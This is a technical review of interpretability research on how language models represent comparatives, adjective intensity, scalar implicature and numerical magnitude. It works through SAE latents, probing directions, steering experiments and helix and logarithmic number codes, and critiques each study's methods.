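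Neuronpedia lists a latent in GPT-2 small that promotes both "bigger" and "smaller", so it can't simply stand for "more". According to one automatic description, the latent responds to comparisons in which one thing is larger than another. It raises "bigger" the most, with a score of 3.40, followed by "larger" (2.57), "smaller" (2.18) and "taller" (1.93).

Its position in the model suggests an even narrower reading. The SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, when the vector contains only the token and its position, so the latent can only respond to particular tokens and can't detect that a sentence compares two things. It is active on about 9 in every 100,000 tokens, which fits a single word such as "bigger" better than comparatives in general, since "more" and "better" are far more common.

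The list of promoted words doesn't show that the latent has a broader meaning either. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into token scores. A latent that points along the vector for "bigger" will therefore also promote words with similar vectors. "Smaller" would appear on the list because its vector is similar to the one for "bigger", just as the vectors for "hot" and "cold" have a high cosine similarity.

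A second latent in the same SAE supports this reading. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes "larger" the most, followed by "bigger", "smaller" and "wider". If the SAE had learned one feature for size comparison, it probably would not have separate latents for two near-synonyms. Both latents also promote plain forms, "big" for one and "large" for the other, as we would expect if each represents a word and its neighbours.

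Features from deeper layers can depend on several words. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, trained a single SAE on the middle half of the layers in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For each input, a small network selects which layer's activation to feed into the SAE. One feature from the deeper layers is labeled as the pattern "more [X] than [Y]". This feature is closer to comparison than the GPT-2 latents are, because its label describes a construction instead of a single word.

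The label fits several meanings, because the "more ... than" pattern covers "more expensive than useful", "more apples than pears" and "more a poet than a novelist". The first compares the degrees of two properties, the second compares the numbers of two things, and the third compares how well two descriptions fit. A feature that responds equally to all three would represent the construction rather than position on a scale.

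### Degree among grammatical features

Linguists treat degree as a grammatical feature, like number and tense. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to identify the inflection of words, including degree, in 25 models and six languages. In English, linear probes identified inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy in nearly every layer, but they identified the word itself less accurately in later layers. A model may therefore still encode that a word is a comparative in layers where linear probes identify the adjective less accurately.

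The overall accuracy is weak evidence about degree, however, because comparatives and superlatives were among the categories with the most errors, together with rare verb forms. Li and Subramani found that accuracy rose with frequency, so the probes may have had too few examples of these forms. The labels also suit inflected words better than phrases. In "more careful", the annotation scheme they used marks "more" as comparative and "careful" as a plain adjective, so a probe trained on these labels doesn't have to treat "more careful" as a unit.

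Li and Subramani also added difference vectors to activations to change one inflection into another, for example the past tense into the "-ing" form. This usually worked, but they judged success by their own probe, not by the words the model wrote. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the text a model generated.

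Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether languages share grammatical features. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, then selected the 32 latents that most influenced a probe for each concept in each of up to 23 languages. For some concepts, the overlap between languages was as high as 50%. Changing a single latent while the models translated a sentence was often enough to change the grammar of the translation. These interventions covered tense, gender and number, but not degree.

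Extending the experiment to degree would help separate spelling from grammar, because French usually forms the comparative with a separate word ("bigger" is "plus grand"). A latent that responds to both forms and makes a model produce comparatives in both languages could not be tracking the English ending "-er".

### Ending, grammatical category or meaning

A feature that is active on "taller" but not on "tall" could be tracking the ending "-er", the grammatical category of comparatives, or the meaning that one thing has more of a property than another. Pairs such as "tall" and "taller" can't distinguish these possibilities because all three change together. Other phrases separate them:

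| Phrase | Ends in "-er" | Comparative | Means more of the named property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "taller" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "worse" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "more careful" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "less careful" | No | Yes | No |
| "exceeds in height" | No | No | Yes |
| "teacher" | Yes | No | No |

*A Freely Available Wide Coverage Morphological Analyzer for English* describes a program that derives "funkier" from "funky" by rule but stores "better" as an exception under "good". Although "better" is irregular, it still ends in "-er", so "worse" is a cleaner test of how models encode irregular comparatives.

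Suppose that v is the average difference between plain adjectives and their "-er" forms. A researcher could project each phrase's activation onto v and fit

h · v = β₀ + β₁(ending) + β₂(category) + β₃(meaning)

where each term in brackets is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With only "tall" and "taller", the data determine the sum β₁ + β₂ + β₃ but not the separate values. The other phrases make it possible to estimate each one. Every phrase would need a similar control, such as "student" for "teacher" and "very careful" for "more careful", so that differences between nouns and adjectives, or between one word and two, don't affect the result.

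Ordinary text provides few examples that show whether a model applies the "-er" ending as a rule. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) examined word forms in GPT-2's generated text that did not appear in its training data. It found six new comparatives, including "more androcentric", all formed with "more" rather than "-er". The baseline text had ten new comparatives, also all formed with "more", so the absence of "-er" forms doesn't show that GPT-2 can't add the ending to new words. Prompting a model to complete a sentence with an invented adjective, such as "This one is zoopy, but that one is even", would test the rule directly.

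Testing for meaning requires an intervention, and "less" is especially useful for this. For example, the base prompt "The first box is less expensive than the second. The more expensive box is the" should lead to "second". The source prompt replaces "less" with "more" and should lead to "first". The researcher patches the activation of the first "expensive" in the base prompt along v̂, the unit vector in the direction of v, so that its projection on v̂ matches that of the same word in the source prompt.

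Both prompts contain a comparative at this position. If v̂ represents only the grammatical category, the two projections should be about equal, and the patch should have almost no effect. If it represents which box has more of the property, the answer should change to "first". An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because later heads might read "less" directly from its own position. Patching both words would reduce that risk.

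Even a direction that passes this test might not represent magnitude. "Shorter" means more shortness but less height, so a direction for "more of the named property" would group it with "taller", while a direction for height would place the two on opposite sides.

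## How the strength of an adjective is encoded

"Pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous" increase in strength, but their spelling doesn't show it as the endings of "taller" and "tallest" do, so a model has to learn their order from how people use them. A model that orders such words correctly can't be relying on a rule for forming comparatives.

### A direction from mild to extreme

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for intensity in BERT-base, a 12-layer model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. They used sets of adjectives that people had already ordered by strength. They put every word in a set into the same ten sentences, recorded its activation in each, and computed a difference vector

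d = average of [h(strongest word) − h(mildest word)]

over all sentences and sets. To rank new words, they took the cosine between each word's activation and d, with a higher cosine meaning a stronger word. The plain projection h · d gave very similar rankings.

Suppose that activations have two entries, one for the topic and one for strength. If good = (2, 1) and awesome = (2.5, 3), their difference is (0.5, 2). If old = (−1, 1) and ancient = (−1.5, 3), their difference is (−0.5, 2). The average is d = (0, 2), because the leftover topic entries cancel. This direction then ranks three words that played no part in building it:

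| Word | Invented vector | h · d | Cosine with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretty | (4, 1) | 2 | 0.24 |
| beautiful | (4, 2) | 4 | 0.45 |
| gorgeous | (4, 3) | 6 | 0.60 |

Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested the method on three datasets, DeMelo, Crowd and Wilkinson. Each contains half-scales, which cover only one end of a scale, so "ugly" and "hideous" are in a different half-scale from "pretty" and "gorgeous". The score is the share of word pairs for which the method correctly identifies the stronger word or a tie. When they built d from one dataset to test it on another, they left out any half-scale whose mildest or strongest word also appeared in the test data.

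They compared the direction with two simple rules, one that ranks rarer words as stronger and one that ranks words with fewer dictionary senses as stronger. They also built the same kind of direction from word2vec vectors, which stay the same in every context.

| Dataset | Half-scales | Word pairs | BERT direction | word2vec direction | Frequency | Number of senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
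| DeMelo | 87 | 548 | 64.6% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 49.3% |
| Crowd | 79 | 330 | 73.9% | 65.7% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| Wilkinson | 21 | 61 | 91.8% | 80.3% | 75.4% | 72.1% |

Scores on DeMelo are low partly because 44% of its half-scales contain ties, and a continuous score almost never ranks two words as exactly equal. Wilkinson has no ties, but it is so small that one pair changes the score by 1.6 percentage points. The BERT scores are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each test, while the frequency and sense rules involved no such selection. The best layers were mostly in the upper half of the model.

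The direction worked less well when Garí Soler and Apidianaki used it to interpret indirect answers. If someone asks "Was it a good ad?" and hears "It was a great ad", the reply means yes because "great" is at least as strong as "good". The best version interpreted 74.0% of such exchanges correctly, compared with 69.1% for always answering yes.

### Larger models and decoder models

Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, gave the model each half-scale as a list, such as "good great wonderful awesome", instead of putting each adjective into its own copy of a sentence. They shuffled each list ten times and averaged each word's activations, so that a word's position in the list wouldn't reveal its rank. They then applied the same subtraction and ranking to BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model trained differently.

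Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with separate sentences, then the accuracy with lists. The direction comes from Crowd for the DeMelo test and from DeMelo for the other two tests.

| Model | Parameters | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 64.6%, 63.9% | 73.5%, 70.6% | 90.2%, 96.7% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 69.5%, 67.3% | 73.1%, 72.7% | 91.8%, 90.2% |
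| RoBERTa-base | 123 million | 54.0%, 64.8% | 64.5%, 74.8% | 82.0%, 93.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 354 million | 59.5%, 66.4% | 68.2%, 75.2% | 83.6%, 93.4% |

Presenting the adjectives together in a list improved every RoBERTa result, by 7 to 11 points, but lowered most of BERT's. One explanation is that the model can compare words that appear together. If so, the activation of "great" may partly encode how it compares with its neighbours, as well as its own strength.

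Lin and colleagues conclude that larger models don't always encode more intensity information, partly because BERT had the best score on two of the three datasets. But RoBERTa is barely larger than BERT, so that comparison is better evidence about training than about size. Comparisons within each family are fairer. BERT-large did better than BERT-base on DeMelo, about the same on Crowd with separate sentences, and worse on Wilkinson with lists, though by only four pairs. The results show no consistent benefit from size in this narrow range, and they can't be extrapolated to models with billions of parameters.

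For larger models, Lin and colleagues used prompts and the probabilities of phrases. A model that has learned the order should assign a higher probability to "good but not awesome" than to "awesome but not good". Flan-T5-xl, with 3.5 billion parameters, ordered 68.4% of the DeMelo pairs correctly, compared with 63.3% for the 11-billion-parameter version. GPT-4 scored 66.6%. Falcon-7B-instruct scored 45.2%, below BERT-base's 56.9% on the same kind of test.

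Falcon's activations may still encode intensity despite its poor score. BERT-base's own score on phrases was well below the 64.6% reached using its activations, and Lin and colleagues didn't build an intensity direction for Falcon. Falcon and GPT-4, like Llama and Claude, are decoder models, which predict each token from the text before it. All the evidence for an intensity direction comes from BERT-type models, and none of these studies repeats the ranking test on a decoder model's activations. Repeating it with lists would need some care, because a decoder's activations for the first word in a list can't be affected by the words after it.

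### Whether the direction means "how strong"

A direction built from some scales also ranks words on others, even when it is built from a single pair of words. Garí Soler and Apidianaki subtracted the vector for "good" from the vector for "awesome", and the resulting direction scored 65.3% on DeMelo and 70.9% on Crowd, close to their results with directions built from whole datasets. DeMelo includes scales such as "thick, dense, impenetrable", which have little to do with how good something is. Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing an abstract code for the strength of an adjective. It is compatible with the finding that antonym axes mostly have separate directions, since a model could share intensity across scales but keep polarity separate for each.

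As with comparatives, the direction could also encode rarity, because the strongest word is less common than the mildest in 75% of the half-scales. BERT's activations strongly reflect how common a word is. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found word frequency in the top two principal components of its word representations, and *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) found that frequency distorts the cosine similarities between words. The calculation in the invented example would be the same if the second entry stood for rarity.

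In English, d scores 7 to 16 points higher than the frequency rule. If it encoded only frequency, the two should score about the same. The margin is less reliable in other languages. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking*, translated DeMelo and Wilkinson into French, Spanish and Greek and tested BERT-type models for each language. On the translated DeMelo, the best direction beat frequency by 67.0% to 58.5% in Spanish, but only by 61.0% to 60.2% in French, and it lost by 58.9% to 59.6% in Greek. On the smaller Wilkinson dataset, it beat frequency in all three languages. Frequency probably accounts for only part of the direction. Reporting accuracy separately for the quarter of half-scales where the strongest word isn't rarer would make this clearer.

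Adverbs are another useful control because they change the strength of a phrase without changing the adjective. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) cites a 1959 survey in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" behaved like stable multipliers of an adjective's perceived intensity. If a direction encodes strength, "hot" should therefore have a higher projection on it after "very" than after "slightly". A direction that encodes rarity would tend to give the opposite order, because "slightly" is rarer than "very".

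Pleasantness alone can't explain why the direction from "good" to "awesome" scored 65.3% on DeMelo, although "awesome" is more pleasant than "good" as well as stronger. A direction for pleasantness would rank "good" and "awesome" correctly but reverse "bad" and "horrible". If it ordered a share p of the positive pairs correctly, it would order about 1 − p of the negative pairs correctly. Among the DeMelo adjectives listed in two sentiment dictionaries, 51% are positive and 49% negative, so it would score about 50% overall.

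Arousal is harder to rule out, since "awesome" and "horrible" are both more emotionally charged than their milder partners. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found axes for valence and arousal in modern decoder models (Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that the same two dimensions organise emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

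Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 words onto Llama's valence and arousal axes. The projections correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Steering along the arousal axis still made the generated text more aroused without noticeably changing how positive it was. Steering towards either pleasant or unpleasant text also raised arousal, as moving to a stronger word at either end of a scale might. To separate arousal from intensity, researchers could test whether an arousal axis ranks unemotional words such as "damp", "moist" and "wet" by strength.

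Using half-scales also means that the direction can represent intensity but not magnitude. Suppose "awesome" minus "good" is s + p and "horrible" minus "bad" is s − p, where s is a component for strength and p is one for polarity. Averaging the two differences leaves s, an intensity direction separate from polarity. It would give high values to both "scalding" and "freezing", so it couldn't order temperatures. A stronger word can also mean a smaller magnitude, as on the DeMelo scale that runs from "soft" through "quiet" to "silent", where stronger words mean less sound.

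Positive and negative adjectives may not completely share one strength component, either. The direction from "bad" to "horrible" scored 61.1% on DeMelo and 64.8% on Crowd, 4 to 6 points below the direction from "good" to "awesome". Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT represents "good" and "awesome" better because they are more common than "bad" and "horrible". But with word2vec the negative pair did better, which frequency doesn't explain. Measuring accuracy separately on positive and negative half-scales would show how well each direction works at the opposite end.

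The direction d also fails to distinguish gradable adjectives from relational ones such as "wooden" and "chemical". Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) expected relational adjectives to be nearly perpendicular to d, since intensity doesn't apply to them. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds, classifying adjectives by the size of their cosine with d was only 54.9% accurate. A classifier using BERT's whole activation reached 94.6%, so the model represents the distinction, but not mainly along d.

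This failure doesn't rule out that the model encodes strength. If mild words point one way along d and extreme words the other, a word of medium strength will also be nearly perpendicular to d. A researcher can still use the direction to order words they have already placed on one scale, even if it can't be used to identify which words belong on a scale.

### When "good" means "not excellent"

The strength of a word also affects what listeners infer when a speaker doesn't use a stronger one. "Some cookies were eaten" is literally true if all of them were, but listeners usually conclude that some were left. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. It is stronger for some pairs of words than for others, a variation known as scalar diversity. For example, "some" strongly suggests "not all", while "good" only weakly suggests "not excellent".

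A model can be good at ordering adjectives by strength without being good at predicting what people infer from them. Lin and colleagues asked four models whether a speaker who used a weaker adjective meant that the stronger one didn't apply, and compared the answers with human judgments on 152 examples. GPT-4 was one of the best models at ordering adjectives, but it answered "no" at least 90% of the time and had an average F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.82 for Flan-T5-xxl.

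Results also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models on 60 word pairs. After "The movie is good", Qwen2 rarely gave "The movie is not excellent" a higher probability than "The movie is excellent". When a prompt offered both sentences as numbered options, in many tests Qwen2 chose the one with "not" almost every time. But that sentence was always option 1, so a preference for the first option could explain this. Human-like differences between word pairs appeared only for some combinations of model and prompt, and larger Qwen2 models weren't consistently better.

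In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), Cho looked for these differences in activations instead. The study covers 121 word pairs, including verbs and quantifiers as well as adjectives, and four families of decoder models: Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Each item has three sentences:

- The anchor uses the weaker word: "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun."
- The logical version uses the stronger word: "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun."
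- The pragmatic version negates the stronger word: "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun."

Cho extracted activations from several layers and joined them into one vector per sentence. The steering vector v is the difference between the vectors for the pragmatic and logical versions, estimated from three examples of each word pair. Adding αv to the anchor's vector a moves it towards the pragmatic reading. An item counts as pragmatic if a + αv has a higher cosine similarity to the pragmatic version than to the logical one.

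In the uniform condition, every item received the same α. In the graded condition, Cho sorted the word pairs into five grades using human data on scalar diversity and gave the higher grades a larger α. The table shows the percentage-point increase in Llama 3's share of pragmatic readings.

| Grade | Example | Uniform steering | Graded steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | some, all | 83 | 83 |
| B | warm, hot | 92 | 79 |
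| C | good, excellent | 81 | 30 |
| D | big, enormous | 91 | 4 |
| E | pretty, beautiful | 94 | 0 |

Cho concludes that the models encode graded sensitivity and that graded steering can recover it. But the grades determined the steering strength, so a larger effect in the higher grades is what we would expect even if the activations contained no information about scalar diversity. The general increase is also close to guaranteed. If the pragmatic vector p and the logical vector l have the same length, the steered anchor is closer to p whenever

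a · (p − l) + α v · (p − l) > 0

v is an average of differences like p − l, so the second term will usually be positive, and a large enough α will then make the whole sum positive. The two versions also differ mainly in the word "not", so v may be a direction for negation.

The uniform condition is a better test because it steers every item equally. In that condition, grade E shifted at least as much as grade A in all four models, although a grade that starts with more pragmatic readings has less room to increase. The best evidence of graded information is a moderate correlation (0.27 to 0.39) between the items' preferences before steering and after graded steering. Since the grades largely determine the result of graded steering, the original preferences probably follow the grades to some extent. That could reflect differences between kinds of word, since many of the pairs in grade A are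 quantifiers or verbs and most of those in grade E are adjectives.

Cho notes that similarity between activations may not match how users would interpret a model's answers. The method shifts vectors after extracting them and doesn't feed them back into the model, so it can't show any effect on what the model writes. A stronger experiment would add v during the run, increase α by the same steps for every word pair, and record the α at which the model begins to answer that a "good" movie wasn't excellent. If "some" changed to "not all" at a lower α than "pretty" changed to "not beautiful", the order would come from the model rather than the grades.

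## How the size of a number is laid out in activations

The strength of an adjective has no exact value, so researchers can only check whether a model places "gorgeous" beyond "beautiful". With numbers, they can also measure how far apart the model places them, because the difference and ratio between, say, 38 and 47 are known. Their findings seem incompatible. Some researchers describe a line with logarithmic spacing, while others describe a linear code, a circle for each digit, or a set of waves.

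### What each layout predicts

On a linear scale, 1 and 10 are as far apart as 100 and 109. On a logarithmic scale, distance depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so 1 and 10 are about 27 times as far apart as 100 and 109 (2.30 versus 0.086 in natural logarithms).

A digit code represents a number's digits separately rather than its overall size. Suppose a model uses a separate circle of radius 1 for each digit position, with 9 next to 0, and treats 1 as 001. Two digits k steps apart on a circle are then 2 sin(πk/10) apart, and the distances for the three positions combine by Pythagoras' theorem to give the distance between two numbers.

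| Pair | Linear | Logarithmic | Digit circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 2.30 | 0.87 |
| 100 and 109 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 100 and 105 | 5 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| 100 and 600 | 500 | 1.79 | 2.00 |

With digit circles, 105 and 600 are equally far from 100, and 109 is closer to 100 than 105 is.

A helix combines a line with one or more circles. If its parts are perpendicular, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference, so 1 and 10 are again as far apart as 100 and 109. But a larger difference doesn't always mean a larger distance. Numbers that differ by 10 may be closer together than numbers that differ by 5, because they share a last digit.

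An activation with 4,096 dimensions can encode a number along a line and on several circles at once, so evidence for one layout does not necessarily count against another. Researchers can also easily find the layout their method was designed to detect.

### Logarithmic spacing and "linear" probes

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for a number line in six models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts contained a few examples such as "52=52", followed by a new number and an equals sign. They recorded the activation at that last sign, using groups of numbers around successive powers of ten. They then fitted the gaps between the groups' average positions on the first principal component:

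gap after group i ≈ αβⁱ

If position were proportional to the number, each gap would be ten times the one before, so β would be 10. If spacing were logarithmic, the gaps would be equal, so β would be 1. The measured values ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, much closer to logarithmic than to linear. The numbers were in nearly perfect order in five of the models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose rank correlation of 0.41 makes its β hard to interpret.

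With powers of ten, a code that only counted digits would also produce equal gaps. AlQuabeh and colleagues controlled for this with random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers. In Pythia 2.8B, the strings gave a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as the 0.94 and 0.54 for numbers, so length could explain much of the apparent number line in that model. Length is a poor explanation for GPT-2 Large, where the letter strings had a rank correlation of only 0.11.

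The spacing also depended on how the researchers chose the axis. When they used partial least squares, which finds a direction along which activations vary with the labels, and supplied the numbers themselves as labels, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Activations evidently vary with a number's size along several directions, and the spacing isn't the same along all of them.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, seem to contradict the logarithmic account, but the conflict is mostly about the word "linear". They trained ridge probes on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, using addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Because the numbers varied so widely, they used the logarithm of each number x as its label:

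log₂ x ≈ w · h + b

The prediction is a linear function of the activation h, but its target is the logarithm of the number. Its success is consistent with numbers being spaced logarithmically along w. Cacioli misreads this study as having favoured linear over logarithmic targets.

The predictions correlated strongly with the labels at every layer, yet fewer than half were within 1% of the right number. The labels run from about 3 to 33, so an error of 0.1 is small compared with their range, and if it were typical, R² would still exceed 0.999. But it corresponds to an error of about 7% in the number. The probes therefore recovered approximate size, but not precisely enough for exact arithmetic.

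Zhu and colleagues also found signs that models encode each digit separately. While Mistral 7B was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the activation at the "6" with one from a run where that digit was 9, and the answer rose by exactly 300. A probe at the same token could recover the value of all the digits up to that point, but the patch changed only that one digit's contribution to the answer.

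### Circles, helices and waves

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested the digit code directly in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit t, they trained a probe with two outputs to predict

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The angle of the output then gives the digit. The probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, on numbers up to 2,000 that they were not trained on. Using a single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The Llama result is more surprising because a number such as 375 is a single token in Llama, so the input isn't already split into digits.

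To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva edited the activation to reverse the sign of both outputs of one probe. This should move the digit to the opposite side of its circle, turning 375 into 325. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", the model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a similar change along a linear direction. The circles therefore have some influence on the answer, but most of the edits didn't produce the intended number, and the researchers say the model may encode numbers in several redundant ways. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar circular arrangement of digits in deeper layers and finds that linear probes do poorly on three-digit arithmetic.

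Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the circles. They modelled the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The list has nine entries, and the matrix C maps them into the model's activation space. They fitted this form to the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

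They then replaced GPT-J's real activation with the fitted helix while the model was adding two numbers. The table shows the largest increase at any layer in the model's score for the correct sum.

| What they patched in | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

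The helix preserved most of what the model needed for addition. Removing its linear part made little difference, although the circle with period 100 also carries rough information about size. This is strong evidence for periodic codes in addition, but the helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. None of the tasks required judging which number was larger. GPT-J's main axis also has a sharp break at 100, where numbers gain a third digit, so a helix fitted up to 99 may not continue smoothly beyond it.

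Other researchers have fitted more general sets of waves. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe based on sine waves decodes number embeddings almost perfectly in several models, though OLMo 2 32B departs from the pattern. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to later layers and to numbers in ordinary sentences. Their probe has one wave for each feature k that it extracts, and the value of that wave at the number n is

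aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖn)

Training sets the height, starting point and frequency of each wave. The probe selects the number from 0 to 999 whose wave values best match the activation. Across six models, it was more than 90% accurate on new numbers in most tests, and most weak results came from the first and last layers. Probes trained only on bare arithmetic transferred poorly to ordinary sentences, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that use artificial prompts.

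High accuracy here means that the activation identifies the number, not that it places 47 close to 48. A wave with a long period changes little between neighbouring numbers, so it keeps them close together, while one with a short period separates them. A model could use the long waves for approximate size and the short ones for exact digits.

### Weber's law and efficient coding

Logarithmic spacing has a well-known counterpart in human perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can detect is proportional to the size of what they are judging:

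ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. If k is 0.2, a person can just distinguish 100 from 120, and 200 from 240. A logarithmic code with constant noise would have this property, because ln(120/100) equals ln(240/200). Moyer and Landauer found a related effect in 1967. People took longer to decide which of two written digits was larger when the digits were close in value.

One explanation for Weber's law is efficient coding. Suppose that a system has a limited range of internal positions. It conveys the most information if it uses all of them equally often, which requires giving more room to values that occur more often. If f(s) is the position of a value s and p(s) is how often s occurs, then

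f′(s) ∝ p(s)

When p(s) is proportional to 1/s, f(s) is proportional to ln s. Small numbers are much more common than large ones in text, so a language model might also learn to space numbers logarithmically.

Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The frequency of a number s fell roughly as 1/s^0.77. Putting that into the formula gives a position proportional to s^0.23, which is less compressed than a logarithm. The numbers 1 and 10 would then be about 12 times farther apart than 100 and 109, compared with 27 times under logarithmic spacing. Cacioli considers the frequencies close enough to 1/s to predict approximately logarithmic spacing.

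### Numbers, durations and distances

Cacioli's study goes beyond numbers. It compares linear and logarithmic spacing for three kinds of magnitude:

- 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000
- 19 durations from one second to one year
- 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres

Cacioli tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on all three, averaging each item's activations over several sentences. The main analysis covered the upper half of the layers. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and criteria before collecting data, then added an exploratory test of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on numbers only.

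Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at all 16 primary layers in Llama and Mistral, for all three kinds of magnitude, and at all 14 in Qwen. For numbers in Llama, logarithmic distances explained 83% to 88% of the variance at the best layers, compared with 14% to 32% for linear distances. Cacioli also fitted distances of the form |a^β − b^β|, where a β of 1 is linear and a β near 0 is almost logarithmic. For numbers, β was about 0.01 in all three models, which is much stronger compression than the β of 0.23 that the simple efficient-coding formula gives for the measured frequencies. For durations, this power law fitted better than a pure logarithm at 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 in Mistral.

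Cacioli also separated the effect of a number's size from that of its length. The logarithm of the number explained 55% to 63% of the variance in distances on its own, and the digit count 8% to 15%, so length is unlikely to produce the whole pattern. But digit count is different from the digits themselves, which Levy and Geva found are represented in circles. Cacioli's set could hardly reveal a pattern that repeats with the last digit, because every number above 9 except 15 ends in zero.

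The study also did not test for waves. Cacioli planned to look for them only if the simpler fits explained less than 20% of the variance at most layers, and the fits never explained that little. The paper gives the lowest value as 0.68, but calls it a share of variance in one place and a correlation in another. Even if it is a share of variance, up to about a third of the variance was unexplained, so periodic structure could still be present. The results are good evidence that these models space round numbers roughly logarithmically, and they are compatible with the models also using circles to separate neighbouring numbers.

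The evidence for durations and distances is weaker. One second and one day differ by only 0.3% of the gap between one second and one year, so a linear scale would place almost all the shorter durations at nearly the same point, and almost any orderly arrangement would fit better. The phrases also used different units, and "seconds", "minutes" and "hours" are already in order of size. A model that grouped phrases by unit and placed related units near each other could produce much of the logarithmic pattern without representing how long anything lasts. Cacioli's own check supports this concern, because different amounts in the same unit had more similar activations than equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes.

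### Whether behaviour follows the layout

If the models compare quantities using a logarithmic code, their accuracy should depend on the ratio of the two quantities. Cacioli asked the models to choose the larger of two quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on numbers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Weber fraction | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.36) | 0.53 | 0.18 (0.04 to 1.53) |
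| Accuracy on durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Accuracy on distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | Not tested |

Llama's accuracy on numbers rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% greater than the smaller to 89% when it was three times as large. Closeness can't explain all of its mistakes, since it still made some on the pairs that were furthest apart in ratio. The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen lie within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25, but their intervals are too wide to establish a close match. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio, even though its activations had the same logarithmic spacing.

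Both models performed at chance on durations and distances. Cacioli concludes that a model can have an orderly layout without being able to use it, but the mixed units may have made the task harder, since a model has to convert units before it can compare one year with 200 days. Cacioli had registered a plan to switch to a single unit if the unit check failed. It failed, but Cacioli didn't run the single-unit version, reasoning that chance performance showed these domains were compromised whatever the format. That reasoning assumes the format didn't matter, which the single-unit version would have tested.

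The figures for Mistral also conflict. One table gives its accuracy on pairs of ordinary numerals as 50.0%, which Cacioli takes as a sign that Mistral represents size but can't use it for comparison. But the account of the first patching experiment gives the two models' accuracies on numeral comparisons as 97.6% and 99.4%. Unless a difference in prompts or scoring explains the gap, it undermines the conclusion about Mistral.

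Patching tests more directly whether the model uses this layout. Cacioli moved activations along the direction that a probe had learned for the logarithm of a number, then measured the change in the probability of the model's answer. In Llama, the change at layer 5 averaged 0.028, which was 4.07 times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was clearest, the effect was only 1.22 times that of random directions. The paper reports the change at layer 23 inconsistently, as 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the discussion. In Mistral, the effect was 2.85 times that of random directions at an early layer and 2.29 times at the layer with the clearest layout, so by this ratio the two layers differ much less than in Llama.

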